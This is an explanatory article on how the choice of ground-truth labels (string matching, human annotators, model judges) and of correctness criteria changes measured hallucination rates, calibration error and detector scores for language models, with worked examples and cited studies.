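# How the choice of ground-truth label shapes conclusions in reliability research

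## Ground-truth labels and the measurements that depend on them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent answers whether or not they are true. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination, though they disagree about the exact definition. Reliability researchers study how often models hallucinate, whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and whether software can identify false answers without a person checking each one.

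Every reliability study has to establish which answers are right, but researchers rarely look up each of thousands of answers. Instead, they give each answer a ground-truth label, usually "correct" or "incorrect", and treat that label as the truth. The dataset normally supplies one reference answer or a short list of acceptable answers for each question, and some procedure compares the model's answer with them. The label source is whatever makes the comparison, which may be a string-matching rule, a person, another language model or an answer key. Many papers instead use the term "correctness function", as does the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

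### The usual experiment

A researcher has a model answer a set of questions, often trivia, that have reference answers. A label source marks every answer. The researcher then computes a measurement from the marks, and studies differ in this last step.

A hallucination rate is calculated from the marks alone. A calibration study compares the marks with the confidence that the model stated ("90% sure"). A study of a hallucination detector compares them with a score that should be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. This score is often an estimate of the model's uncertainty, such as how much its answers vary when it gets the same question several times. A probing study trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the marks from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output.

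Detectors generally do not use the reference answers as input. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that researchers use the references only to make the labels for scoring the detector. If a label is wrong and the detector is right, researchers count the detector's correct judgment as a mistake.

### Four kinds of label

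String matching is the cheapest. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer once the program has evened out capitals and punctuation. ROUGE-L is more forgiving. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answer and reference, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the answer (precision, $P$) and by the length of the reference (recall, $R$). The usual score combines the two:

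$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, so a study also has to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the thresholds used in published studies. The most common single value in that list is 0.5, but some studies test a range of values from 0.1 to 1.0.

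Human judgement is slower. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators first pick out the specific claims in an answer (names, dates, numbers, places). They then check each claim against the reference, and consult other sources if the reference doesn't settle it.

A model judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer, the answer under test and a prompt explaining how to grade. The prompt strongly affects how strict the judge is. One of the prompts that Valjakka and colleagues test is strict, defining a hallucination as any claim that the reference does not support and forbidding outside knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a lenient prompt, which tells the judge to accept an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference and to ignore any explanation around it.

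The last kind avoids free text. If the question is "Is Paris the capital of France?", the key is "yes" and a program need only compare one word. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, includes a true-or-false format in which the model classifies a ready-made response as correct or hallucinated. The key can still be wrong, and recognising a false answer is a different task from not producing one.

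### One question, five answers

The table below shows how different label sources judge answers to the question "What is the capital of France?", whose reference answer is "Paris". The question, the answer with the false date and the refusal come from the annotation guide of Valjakka and colleagues, and the careful person in the table follows that guide. "Accept" means that the label source gives the answer a favorable label. The ROUGE-L column uses a threshold of 0.3.

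| Answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Careful person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | accept | accept (1.00) | accept | accept | accept |
| "The French capital is Paris" | reject | accept (0.33) | accept | accept | accept |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | reject | reject (0.29) | reject | accept | accept |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | reject | accept (0.40) | reject | accept | reject |
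| "I am not sure" | reject | reject (0.00) | accept (no claim) | not attempted | accept (no false claim) |

No two columns agree. ROUGE-L accepts the answer with the false detail and rejects the one with the true detail because the false answer is shorter. With a one-word reference, any answer of $n$ words that contains "Paris" scores $2/(n+1)$, so the four-word false answer scores higher than the six-word true one. If the threshold were raised to 0.5, only the bare "Paris" would be accepted, as with exact match.

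The strict judge applies reference faithfulness, under which an answer fails if it says anything the reference does not support. This judge rejects the claim about the Seine because the reference is the single word "Paris". The careful person applies factual correctness, under which an answer fails only if it contradicts the reference or states something false, and so accepts the claim about the Seine but rejects the one about 1887. The lenient judge considers only the core answer.

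Two labeling methods can accept the same share of answers and still disagree about which ones are correct. ROUGE-L and the strict judge each accept three of the five answers but give opposite labels to two of them. Reporting only the acceptance rate would hide this disagreement.

The refusal is hard to classify with any two-way label. It passes a test for hallucinations because it contains no false claim, but fails a test for correctness because it doesn't contain the right answer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) puts refusals and hallucinations under one label. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SimpleQA question set, adds a third label, "not attempted", as does the lenient prompt above.

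### What researchers compute from the labels

The numerator of the hallucination rate is the number of answers labeled as containing false content, but the denominator varies. If a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 20% of all questions or 25% of the questions it answered.

- *HalluScore* (2026) divides by all responses: 20/100, or 20%.
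- Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, divide by the questions that the model attempted: 20/80, or 25%.
- Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide by everything short of a fully correct answer, including partly correct answers and abstentions: 20/40, or 50%.

A rate without its denominator is therefore close to meaningless.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Liu and colleagues define it formally: among all answers with confidence $c$, the expected value of the correctness function should be $c$. The label source is thus part of the definition. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) takes from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues. It sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy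 and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five, of which four are labeled "correct", and 60% on the other five, of which two are labeled "correct". The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. A poor model can still have a low ECE. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) shows that a model that always gives the same answer with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. The number of bins also changes the result.

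For a hallucination detector the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plainer reading, which Santilli and colleagues write as

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid h_i = 1,\ h_j = 0)$$

where $g$ is the detector's score and $h$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the probability that a random wrong answer scores above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example with ten questions, let the detector's score be one minus the stated confidence. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in 12, lower in 2, and the same in 10. Counting ties as half gives 17/24, or 0.71.

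Probe accuracy is the share of answers on which the probe's prediction $\hat{\ell}_i$ equals the label $\ell_i$:

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{\ell}_i = \ell_i]$$

If a probe's predictions match the labels on 150 of 200 answers that it did not see in training, its accuracy is 75%. How good that is depends on the balance of the labels. If 120 of the 200 answers are labeled "correct", always predicting "correct" already gets 60%. A probing study uses labels twice, to train the probe and to test it. Santilli and colleagues train a logistic regression probe on the activations at the last token of the answer. They train one version on a model judge's labels and another on ROUGE-L labels, and treat the two as different methods.

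Sensitivity and specificity describe the label source itself:

$$\mathrm{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{truly correct answers it marks correct}}{\text{all truly correct answers}}$$

$$\mathrm{specificity} = \frac{\text{truly wrong answers it marks wrong}}{\text{all truly wrong answers}}$$

If we exclude the refusal in the Paris example and treat the careful person's labels as ground truth, three answers are correct and one is wrong. Exact match then has a sensitivity of 1/3 and a specificity of 1. The corresponding values are 2/3 and 0 for ROUGE-L, 2/3 and 1 for the strict judge, and 1 and 0 for the lenient judge.

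Measuring a model judge's accuracy requires answers with trusted labels. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the judge GPT-5-mini with the human labels of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge accepted 897 of 980 correct answers, a sensitivity of 91.5%, and rejected 869 of 873 wrong ones, a specificity of 99.5%. The sensitivity may be overstated, because the comparison leaves out 147 responses that the judge first called hallucinated and then, on a second look, factual.

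A single figure for agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two labellers assigned labels at random in the same proportions. For the GPT-5-mini comparison, $p_o$ is 0.953 and $p_e$ is 0.499, so kappa is 0.91. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, kappa does not show whether the errors are mostly false positives or false negatives.

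Papers use different names for labeling errors. Valjakka and colleagues call a correct answer labeled "hallucination" a false positive, while Wei and colleagues call a correct answer that their grader marked incorrect a false negative. In *C-FAITH*, both terms describe mistakes by the model under test. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by using the terms strict and lenient errors. Here, false rejection means a correct answer marked wrong, and false acceptance means a wrong answer marked correct. The false rejection rate is one minus the sensitivity, and the false acceptance rate is one minus the specificity.

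### Three ways for a label to be wrong

The AUROC formula above uses $h$, the true correctness of an answer, which nobody has. Santilli and colleagues replace it with $\hat{h}$, the output of the label source, and call the result an estimate of the true AUROC. Every other measure involves the same substitution. In the earlier example of a model with ten answers, if the label source falsely rejects one of the four correct answers given with 90% confidence, the share of wrong answers rises from 40% to 50%, the ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and the AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.60, although the model and its answers have not changed.

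A label can be wrong because the label source applies the wrong criterion. Suppose a study uses the strict judge to measure whether answers are true, and the judge rejects "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The judge has followed its prompt correctly, but the prompt sets a criterion other than truth, so a more capable judge following the same prompt would reject the answer too.

A label can also be wrong because the labeller misapplies a sound criterion. An annotator who is supposed to check every date may miss "founded in 1887", and so may a model judge. Exact match makes this kind of error when it is used to test whether two answers mean the same thing, because it rejects "The French capital is Paris" if the reference answer is worded differently. Using better labellers, or several of them, can help reduce these errors.

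Checking whether labellers agree helps much less when the reference answer is outdated, incomplete or wrong, or when the question is ambiguous. Wei and colleagues found a question in their own dataset that asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce. The car was there in both 2014 and 2015. If the reference lists only one of those years, two labellers who trust it will both mark the other year wrong, and their perfect agreement will look like evidence that the labels are good.

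It can be hard to tell what caused a mismatch without reading the case. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of their questions to a new human answerer, and their grader, a model judge, marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The team inspected those 56 and found that 15 were grader errors, 13 were real mistakes by the person answering, and 28 exposed faults in the questions or references. From these they estimated an error rate of about 3% for the dataset. They inspected only the answers the grader had rejected, so the estimate assumes that it accepted no false ones.

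Bang and colleagues likewise report the two sources of error separately. They found that 97.2% of the reference answers they checked were right and that their judge's decisions on correctness were 95.56% accurate. Figures like these don't show whether the judge was given the right criterion. If the people checking a judge follow the same instruction as the judge, they can agree with it on almost every answer even when that instruction doesn't match what the study was meant to measure.

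## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

A researcher has to decide what makes an answer correct before choosing who or what will judge it. For open questions, the criterion is usually either reference faithfulness or factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues formally define both and measure how much a hallucination rate depends on which one is used.

### The two definitions

Treat an answer $a$ as a set of claims, and let $R$ be the reference. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts $c$. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if

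$$\exists\, c \in a : \ R \not\models c$$

Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if

$$\exists\, c \in a : \ R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } c \text{ is verifiable and false}$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is at least one". A verifiable claim is a specific detail such as a name, date or number. A claim is "false" if an annotator following the study's rules judges it wrong.

The two criteria give different labels to a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the short reference, like the earlier "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The formulas also imply different labels when the addition is too vague to check, as in "Paris, a city close to many hearts".

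The second formula fails any answer that contradicts the reference, so it fails a correct answer if the reference is out of date. Feng and colleagues avoid this by showing their annotators only the question and the answer and having them look up the facts. The annotators reject an answer only for a material error, defined in their grader as a false statement about what was asked. "Paris, founded in 1887" would presumably pass if the question asked only for the city's name. A study that measures "factual correctness" therefore has to specify which errors count.

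Faithfulness is the right target when the answer is supposed to come from a particular text. If a model summarizes a company's annual report and adds the name of the chief executive, which the report doesn't mention, the addition is an error even if the name is right. The same applies to systems that answer from retrieved documents. An open question has no such source text, and the one-word reference is meant to identify the answer, not to list everything true that a model might add.

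### Changing only the criterion

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labeled all the answers for factual correctness. A second labeled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271 (kappa 0.81). By the first annotator's labels, Llama hallucinated in 44.7% of its answers, Gemma in 38.0% and Mistral in 51.0%.

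Seven model judges then labeled the same answers. The faithfulness prompt is the strict one from the previous section. The correctness prompt instructs the judge to accept correct additions and not to treat absence from the reference as a contradiction. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels and the hallucination rates its labels imply for Mistral-7B, calculated from the study's error counts.

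| Judge | Rate, faithfulness prompt | Rate, correctness prompt | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 58.7% | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 53.7% | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 45.0% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.7% | 46.3% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 35.7% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 12.7% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
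| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 52.3% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| *Human label* | *51.0%* | *51.0%* | | |

Of the 300 answers, GPT-5.4 under the faithfulness prompt rejected all 153 that the annotator had marked as hallucinated, but also 144 of the 147 good ones. Under the correctness prompt, it rejected only 40 good answers but accepted 17 hallucinated ones. The answers, references and judge were the same both times, yet the apparent hallucination rate fell by 40 percentage points.

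Claude Opus 4.7 moved by only two points on these answers, and by at most nine on the other models' answers. The study doesn't establish why, but Opus may have read the faithfulness prompt loosely and accepted true additions. If so, it agreed with the human labels because it didn't follow the instruction strictly, which would be a fault in a study that actually measured faithfulness.

Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem. Under the correctness prompt, it accepted 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers. Its labels imply hallucination rates of 22.3% for Gemma, 20.7% for Llama and 12.7% for Mistral, which reverses the human ranking of the three models. Like the other six judges, Llama-3-8B had passed a check on six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition. Passing that check evidently doesn't ensure that a judge will apply the rule correctly to real answers.

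### Separating the criterion from the prompt's layout

The two prompts differ in structure as well as criterion. The faithfulness prompt is a short definition, while the correctness prompt adds numbered rules and a decision tree, and this extra structure could have caused the improvement. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a faithfulness prompt with rules and a tree, and a correctness prompt cut down to a short definition. GPT-5-mini labeled all 900 answers under each of the four prompts. Humans labeled 499 of the answers acceptable and 401 (44.6%) hallucinated.

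| Prompt | Kappa | False rejections | False acceptances | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, short | 0.409 | 266 | 13 | 72.7% |
| Faithfulness, with tree | 0.305 | 317 | 15 | 78.1% |
| Correctness, short | 0.714 | 60 | 67 | 43.8% |
| Correctness, with tree | 0.739 | 56 | 60 | 44.1% |

Switching the criterion changed 30% of the labels with the short layout and 34% with the tree layout. Switching the layout changed 4% of the labels under correctness and 10% under faithfulness. The tree layout reduced agreement under faithfulness, plausibly because it led the judge to apply the unwanted criterion more thoroughly.

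The hallucination rates make the correctness prompts look more accurate than they are. With the tree, 116 of the 900 labels disagree with the annotator's, but false rejections and false acceptances nearly cancel out, so the hallucination rate is within half a percentage point of the rate from the annotator's labels.

If true additions cause the faithfulness judge's false rejections, removing them should reduce those rejections. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. They had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core answer, without rewording. Human auditors discarded two bad extractions. Across the remaining 138, the mean length fell from 48 words to 16, and GPT-5-mini's false rejection rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. For example, the judge rejected an answer stating that the River Yarra flows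 through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria", but accepted the shortened version.

In all, 45 answers went from rejected to accepted and four went from accepted to rejected, so elaboration accounts for more than half of the false rejections in this sample. The share may be higher, because the auditors checked that the core answer had survived but not that every elaboration was gone. Leftover details could explain some of the 32 answers that the judge still rejected.

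### String matching and strict entailment

Valjakka and colleagues also tested a cheaper source of labels on the same 900 answers, an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. They gave the model the reference as the starting text and accepted an answer if the probability that it followed was at least 0.5. This test measures almost nothing but reference faithfulness, and a reference that is only a name, such as "Paris", entails very little. The model rejected 468 of the 499 acceptable answers and accepted six of the 401 hallucinated ones. Its kappa with the human labels was between 0.03 and 0.05.

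ROUGE-L mostly made the opposite error. It accepted nearly half of the hallucinated answers (195) and rejected 63 of the acceptable ones. A wrong answer can easily share words with the reference, especially if it repeats part of the question.

However, the direction of ROUGE-L's errors depends on its threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that best matched the human labels on part of the data and applied it to the rest. The chosen values were around 0.07 for Llama's and Gemma's answers and 0.03 for Mistral's, while published detector studies use 0.3 or 0.5. Under the previous section's formula for one-word references, an answer that contains the reference word fails a threshold of 0.3 if it has six or more words. ROUGE-L would therefore falsely reject many of these long answers at the published thresholds, much as strict entailment does.

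### How far the results carry

The study uses one annotator's labels as the truth throughout and did not adjudicate the 29 disagreements. The annotators agreed less on TruthfulQA (kappa 0.69) than on the other datasets. The study did not record how often annotators had to look beyond the reference. The answering models have only seven to nine billion parameters, and stronger models might add fewer false details, or longer ones.

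The human labelers judged only factual correctness, so a "false rejection" in the tables is an answer that they labeled correct and a judge rejected. The faithfulness judges may still have assessed faithfulness well. Testing that would require human labels for faithfulness, which the study doesn't have.

Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in answers from other systems, including GPT-4 and New Bing. They sampled these answers from EVOUNA, a dataset with labels for whether each answer agrees with the references. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are factually wrong. Like the faithfulness prompt, the reference-based labels erred mainly by rejecting correct answers.

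### Questions with several acceptable answers

Both definitions so far assume that the question has one core answer. Sometimes a reference needs several entries only because that answer has several names, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy". But a request to name a headache drug has several different correct answers, and the question "What is a date?" has several meanings.

Listing the alternatives solves part of the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the prompt tells the judge to accept any listed alternative as a full answer but to reject a response that offers several candidates without choosing one. The list may still be incomplete. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues. The researchers reread answers they had marked wrong, looking for any that fit all three clues. They noted that checking the wrong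 answers of only a few models is unfair to the others. But the experiments had produced 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to annotate, so they extended the answer key and rescored every experiment with it.

An incomplete list of correct answers probably doesn't affect all models' scores equally. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the set of all correct answers to an ambiguous question from the subset that a given model produces, and finds that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of the set. If the reference lists only the most obvious answer, a model that produces more of the alternatives is likely to have more correct answers marked wrong.

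Having several acceptable answers to a question also distorts the measures that researchers test against the labels. Many methods estimate confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, describe a model that is asked about headache drugs 20 times and answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times. Both answers are correct, so the model is right 90% of the time, but agreement with acetaminophen is only 6/20, or 0.3.

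The next test used 12,000 purpose-built questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. As the number of correct answers increased from one to six, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its agreement-based confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The confidence method looked nearly calibrated on single-answer questions but was 26 points underconfident on questions with six correct answers.

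An incomplete reference list can hide a gap between a model's measured confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a question has six correct answers and a model gives each equally often. If confidence is measured as the share of samples that agree with an answer, it is 1/6 for each answer. If the reference lists only one of the six, a sixth of the model's answers count as correct, and the model appears perfectly calibrated. With the full list, its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is still 1/6.

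Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single answer, and another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out information needed to answer, and a response counts as correct only if the model asks for clarification. A lucky guess therefore counts as wrong in the third version, even though the answer is true.

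The researchers scored 16 uncertainty methods by how well they picked out the answers to discard, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random. All 16 did worse when several answers were acceptable. The score for asking the model to state its own confidence fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.26. *MAQA* (2024) likewise found that detectors' AUROC fell more on questions that call for several answers than on a set of ambiguous questions, most of which still require a single answer.

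A label that marks one answer correct or incorrect contains no information about the other answers the model might have given. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) proposes labeling every sampled answer as adequate or not and using the adequate share as the confidence estimate. In one example, two imaginary models give equally varied answers to "What is a date?", but only the first model's answers are all sensible. Both models get the same score for variety, but the first has a higher share of adequate answers. The method needs a classifier to judge adequacy, though, and this second source of labels has its own errors.

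### Partly correct answers

Suppose a model answers "Malia" to the question "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?", and the reference is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". This answer is incorrect under the judge prompt in *Cortex* (2026), which requires a correct answer to fully contain the important information in the reference. It is correct under the judge prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which requires only that some part of the answer align with the reference.

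The answer "Malia" would also pass both of Valjakka and colleagues' criteria, unless one reads it as a claim that she is the only child. Both criteria test the claims an answer makes and ignore what it leaves out. That suits a study of hallucination, but a study that needs complete answers can't treat "not hallucinated" as "correct".

Lenient rules can also let errors through. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to predict hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. Its judge flags an answer only if it invents objects, contradicts the reference or provides "completely incorrect information". An answer that is partly wrong in some other way can pass, and the probe then learns from it as a good answer.

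Some studies add a grade between correct and wrong. *SleuthBench* (2026), which tests data analysis, grades an answer "partial" if, for example, it gives an incomplete list or gets the direction of an effect right but the value wrong. Its reported accuracy counts only fully correct answers. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, 20 partial and 30 wrong, accuracy is 50% by that rule but would be 70% if partial answers counted as correct.

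The choice of label affects some models more than others. When *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer architecture, added a "partially correct" grade, some models that had scored below 30% had many partly correct answers, while the strongest models had few. Grading answers only as correct or incorrect had made these weaker models look further from the right answers than they were. However, *QuArch* also notes that partly correct answers are less useful in practice in a field that often requires precision.

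Middle grades are harder to assign consistently. When Feng and colleagues ran graders twice on the same answers, "partial" and "coarser than the reference" were among the least repeatable outputs. Their own grader therefore gives these categories similar scores, 0.6 and 0.85, when the retrieved evidence is inconclusive, so switching between them changes the result only a little. They set all the grader's scores by hand, but its average error stayed between 0.073 and 0.081 across 729 alternative sets of values.

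Researchers who use a finer scale still have to choose a criterion. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses two five-point scales, one for truthfulness and one for consistency with the reference. On both scales, a 3 means a mixed answer. A true answer that contradicts an outdated reference would get a 5 for truthfulness and a 1 for consistency.

### Long answers

Under both of Valjakka and colleagues' definitions, one bad claim is enough for the whole answer to fail, so the label depends on the answer's length. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, an answer with one claim fails 2% of the time, one with 20 claims fails 33% of the time, and one with 50 claims fails 64% of the time. A model that starts writing longer answers will appear to hallucinate more even if its claims are as reliable as before.

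The usual remedy is to split the answer into claims and label each one. This can reverse which model appears more reliable. Suppose two models each write ten biographies of 20 claims. Model A makes one false claim in every biography, while model B writes nine perfect biographies and one that is entirely false. If any false claim makes the whole answer wrong, A's hallucination rate is 100% and B's is 10%. If each claim is labeled separately, A's rate is 5% and B's is still 10%. A reader who needs whole biographies without errors should prefer B, and one who checks individual facts may prefer A.

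Valjakka and colleagues point out that splitting an answer into claims changes what gets labeled but not the criterion for labeling it. The answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" contains two claims, and somebody still has to decide whether the claim about the river needs support from the reference or only has to be true. Only one claim passes if the criterion is faithfulness to the reference, while both pass if it is factual correctness.

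Labels also become less dependable as answers get longer. Under the correctness prompt, the three judges that agreed best with the main annotator disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). On complete answers of 96 tokens or more, which are still only a paragraph long, they disagreed on 18–19%.

Claim-level labels give every claim the same weight. A biography with the wrong birthplace and one with the wrong profession get the same score if everything else is right, and a model can improve its score by adding obvious facts. The score also depends on how the splitter divides sentences into claims. "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" could be one claim or two. If the model had written "biology" instead of "chemistry", the sentence would be entirely false as one claim but half true as two.

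## Producing labels by string matching, human annotators or a model judge

After researchers define what counts as a correct answer, they use string matching, human annotators or a model judge to apply that definition to thousands of answers. Each method makes characteristic mistakes, and researchers can look for signs of most of them.

### String matching

A matching program first normalizes the answer and the reference, usually by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles such as "the". It then compares the answer with the dataset's list of aliases, or alternative names for the same thing. Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it is identical to an alias, while the looser containment rule accepts any answer that includes one. ROUGE-L instead scores how much the answer's wording overlaps with the reference, so researchers need a threshold for counting an answer as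 correct. They should choose it using human-labeled answers that are not used elsewhere in the study.

String matching costs almost nothing, gives the same label every time, and doesn't depend on a judge model that a company may retire.

Almost all exact-match errors are rejections of correct answers. The usual sign is that acceptance falls as answers get longer, or that one verbose model scores far below the others. Containment also rejects correct paraphrases, and it accepts wrong answers that mention the reference, such as "Canberra is often named, but the capital is Sydney" when the reference is "Canberra". If the program ignores word boundaries, it also accepts "Tirana" when the reference is "Iran". Normalization can also create errors, since removing punctuation turns "1.5" into "15". Reading a few dozen accepted and rejected answers will usually reveal problems like these.

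Exact match suited older question-answering systems because many of them copied a short phrase from a passage, so their answers had the same form as the references. Chat models answer in sentences, so researchers turned to model judges. In *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, Da, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate each answer's agreement with the reference from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.7 as correct. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) uses a judge for free-text answers because exact match would undercount aliases, paraphrases and short explanations, but keeps simple normalization for yes/no/maybe questions.

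Matching remains the best choice where a correct answer has a predictable form:

- For numbers, the program can parse the value, convert the units and accept anything within a stated tolerance.
- For code, it can run the program against tests. The label then means "passed these tests", and a faulty program can pass a thin set of tests.
- For closed lists such as multiple choice, it compares one letter. Most errors come from finding that letter, for example when a model writes "A is tempting, but C is right" and the program takes the first capital. Asking for the final answer on its own line helps, and the study should count unreadable answers separately.

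### Human annotators

Human annotators can check a claim that the reference doesn't mention and notice when a question is ambiguous, but they need written rules to do so consistently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that domain experts define the categories, decision rules, exclusions and examples before anyone builds an automatic grader. For trivia, the rules might cover whether "around 1890" is acceptable for 1889, and whether an answer that gives the right city but the wrong country passes.

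A sound procedure starts with a pilot batch that at least two annotators label independently. They compare results, rewrite the rules that led to disagreements and label the batch again. For the main batch, they need access to sources beyond the reference, and they should note which source settled each case. They shouldn't see which model wrote an answer or what score a detector gave it, since either could bias their labels. An adjudicator, ideally someone who didn't label the batch, then resolves the disagreements.

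The drawback of human annotation is the time it takes. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, needed about 200 person-hours to annotate five models' feedback on 366 faulty student programs, or about six and a half minutes per item. Trivia answers are quicker to check, but even at one minute each, 10,000 of them would take one person a month of full-time work.

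Human annotators make errors mostly when their attention lapses, so they disagree with each other more on longer answers. Researchers can also show annotators some answers twice, without telling them, to measure how often they contradict themselves.

### When competent annotators disagree

Some disagreements between annotators can be resolved. If one annotator overlooked a date, checking a source will settle the matter. If two annotators read a rule differently, the rule needs rewriting, and everyone should relabel the answers it affects. The remaining disagreements reflect real ambiguity, and a two-to-one vote doesn't establish that the third annotator was wrong.

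Suppose three annotators label 100 answers. They all agree that 60 are correct and 20 are incorrect. Of the other 20, 12 get two votes for "correct" and eight get one.

| Treatment of the 20 disputed answers | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exclude them | 75% |
| Use the majority vote | 72% |
| Keep the share of votes as the label | 70.7% |
| Report them separately | 60% correct, 20% wrong, 20% disputed |

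Excluding disputed answers gives the cleanest labels but probably removes the hardest cases. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had four model judges label the opinion a chatbot expressed in each of 300 randomly chosen conversations. Pairs of judges disagreed on 10–22% of them, mainly where the chatbot's position was ambiguous. If the same is true of factual answers, a detector tested only on undisputed answers will perform better in the test than it would in use.

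Using the share of votes as the label preserves the most information. Accuracy and ECE can use these fractional labels directly because both only average the labels, but standard AUROC requires each answer to be labeled right or wrong. Reporting disputed cases separately works with any measure and lets readers see how much the results depend on them.

Dataset builders can also avoid disputes by choosing questions on which people agree. *SimpleQA* (Wei et al.) includes a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. This makes labeling easier, but the dataset's 4,326 questions are more clear-cut than those users ask, so results may not carry over to vaguer questions.

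### Model judges

A model judge is much cheaper than a person and recognizes most paraphrases. Its labels depend on the criterion in the prompt and on several other choices that a study should record.

A model judge that has a reference answer mainly has to compare answers with it. Without one, the judge has to rely on a web search or its own memory. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* used GPT-5-mini to compare answers to short questions with references, and to judge from memory the answers to LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long answers and come without references. In both cases, the model then rechecked from memory the answers it had first rejected, and the researchers discarded any it now judged correct. The two passes conflicted on only 1.4–6.6% of LongFact answers, against 17.8–24.7% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both LongFact passes drew on the same memory,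 so an error in that memory would have produced the same label twice, and the lower conflict rate is not evidence that the LongFact labels are more accurate.

A model judge's labels can also change if the provider changes the model offered under the same name. A study should use one dated version, save the exact prompt and settings, and keep the judge's raw output.

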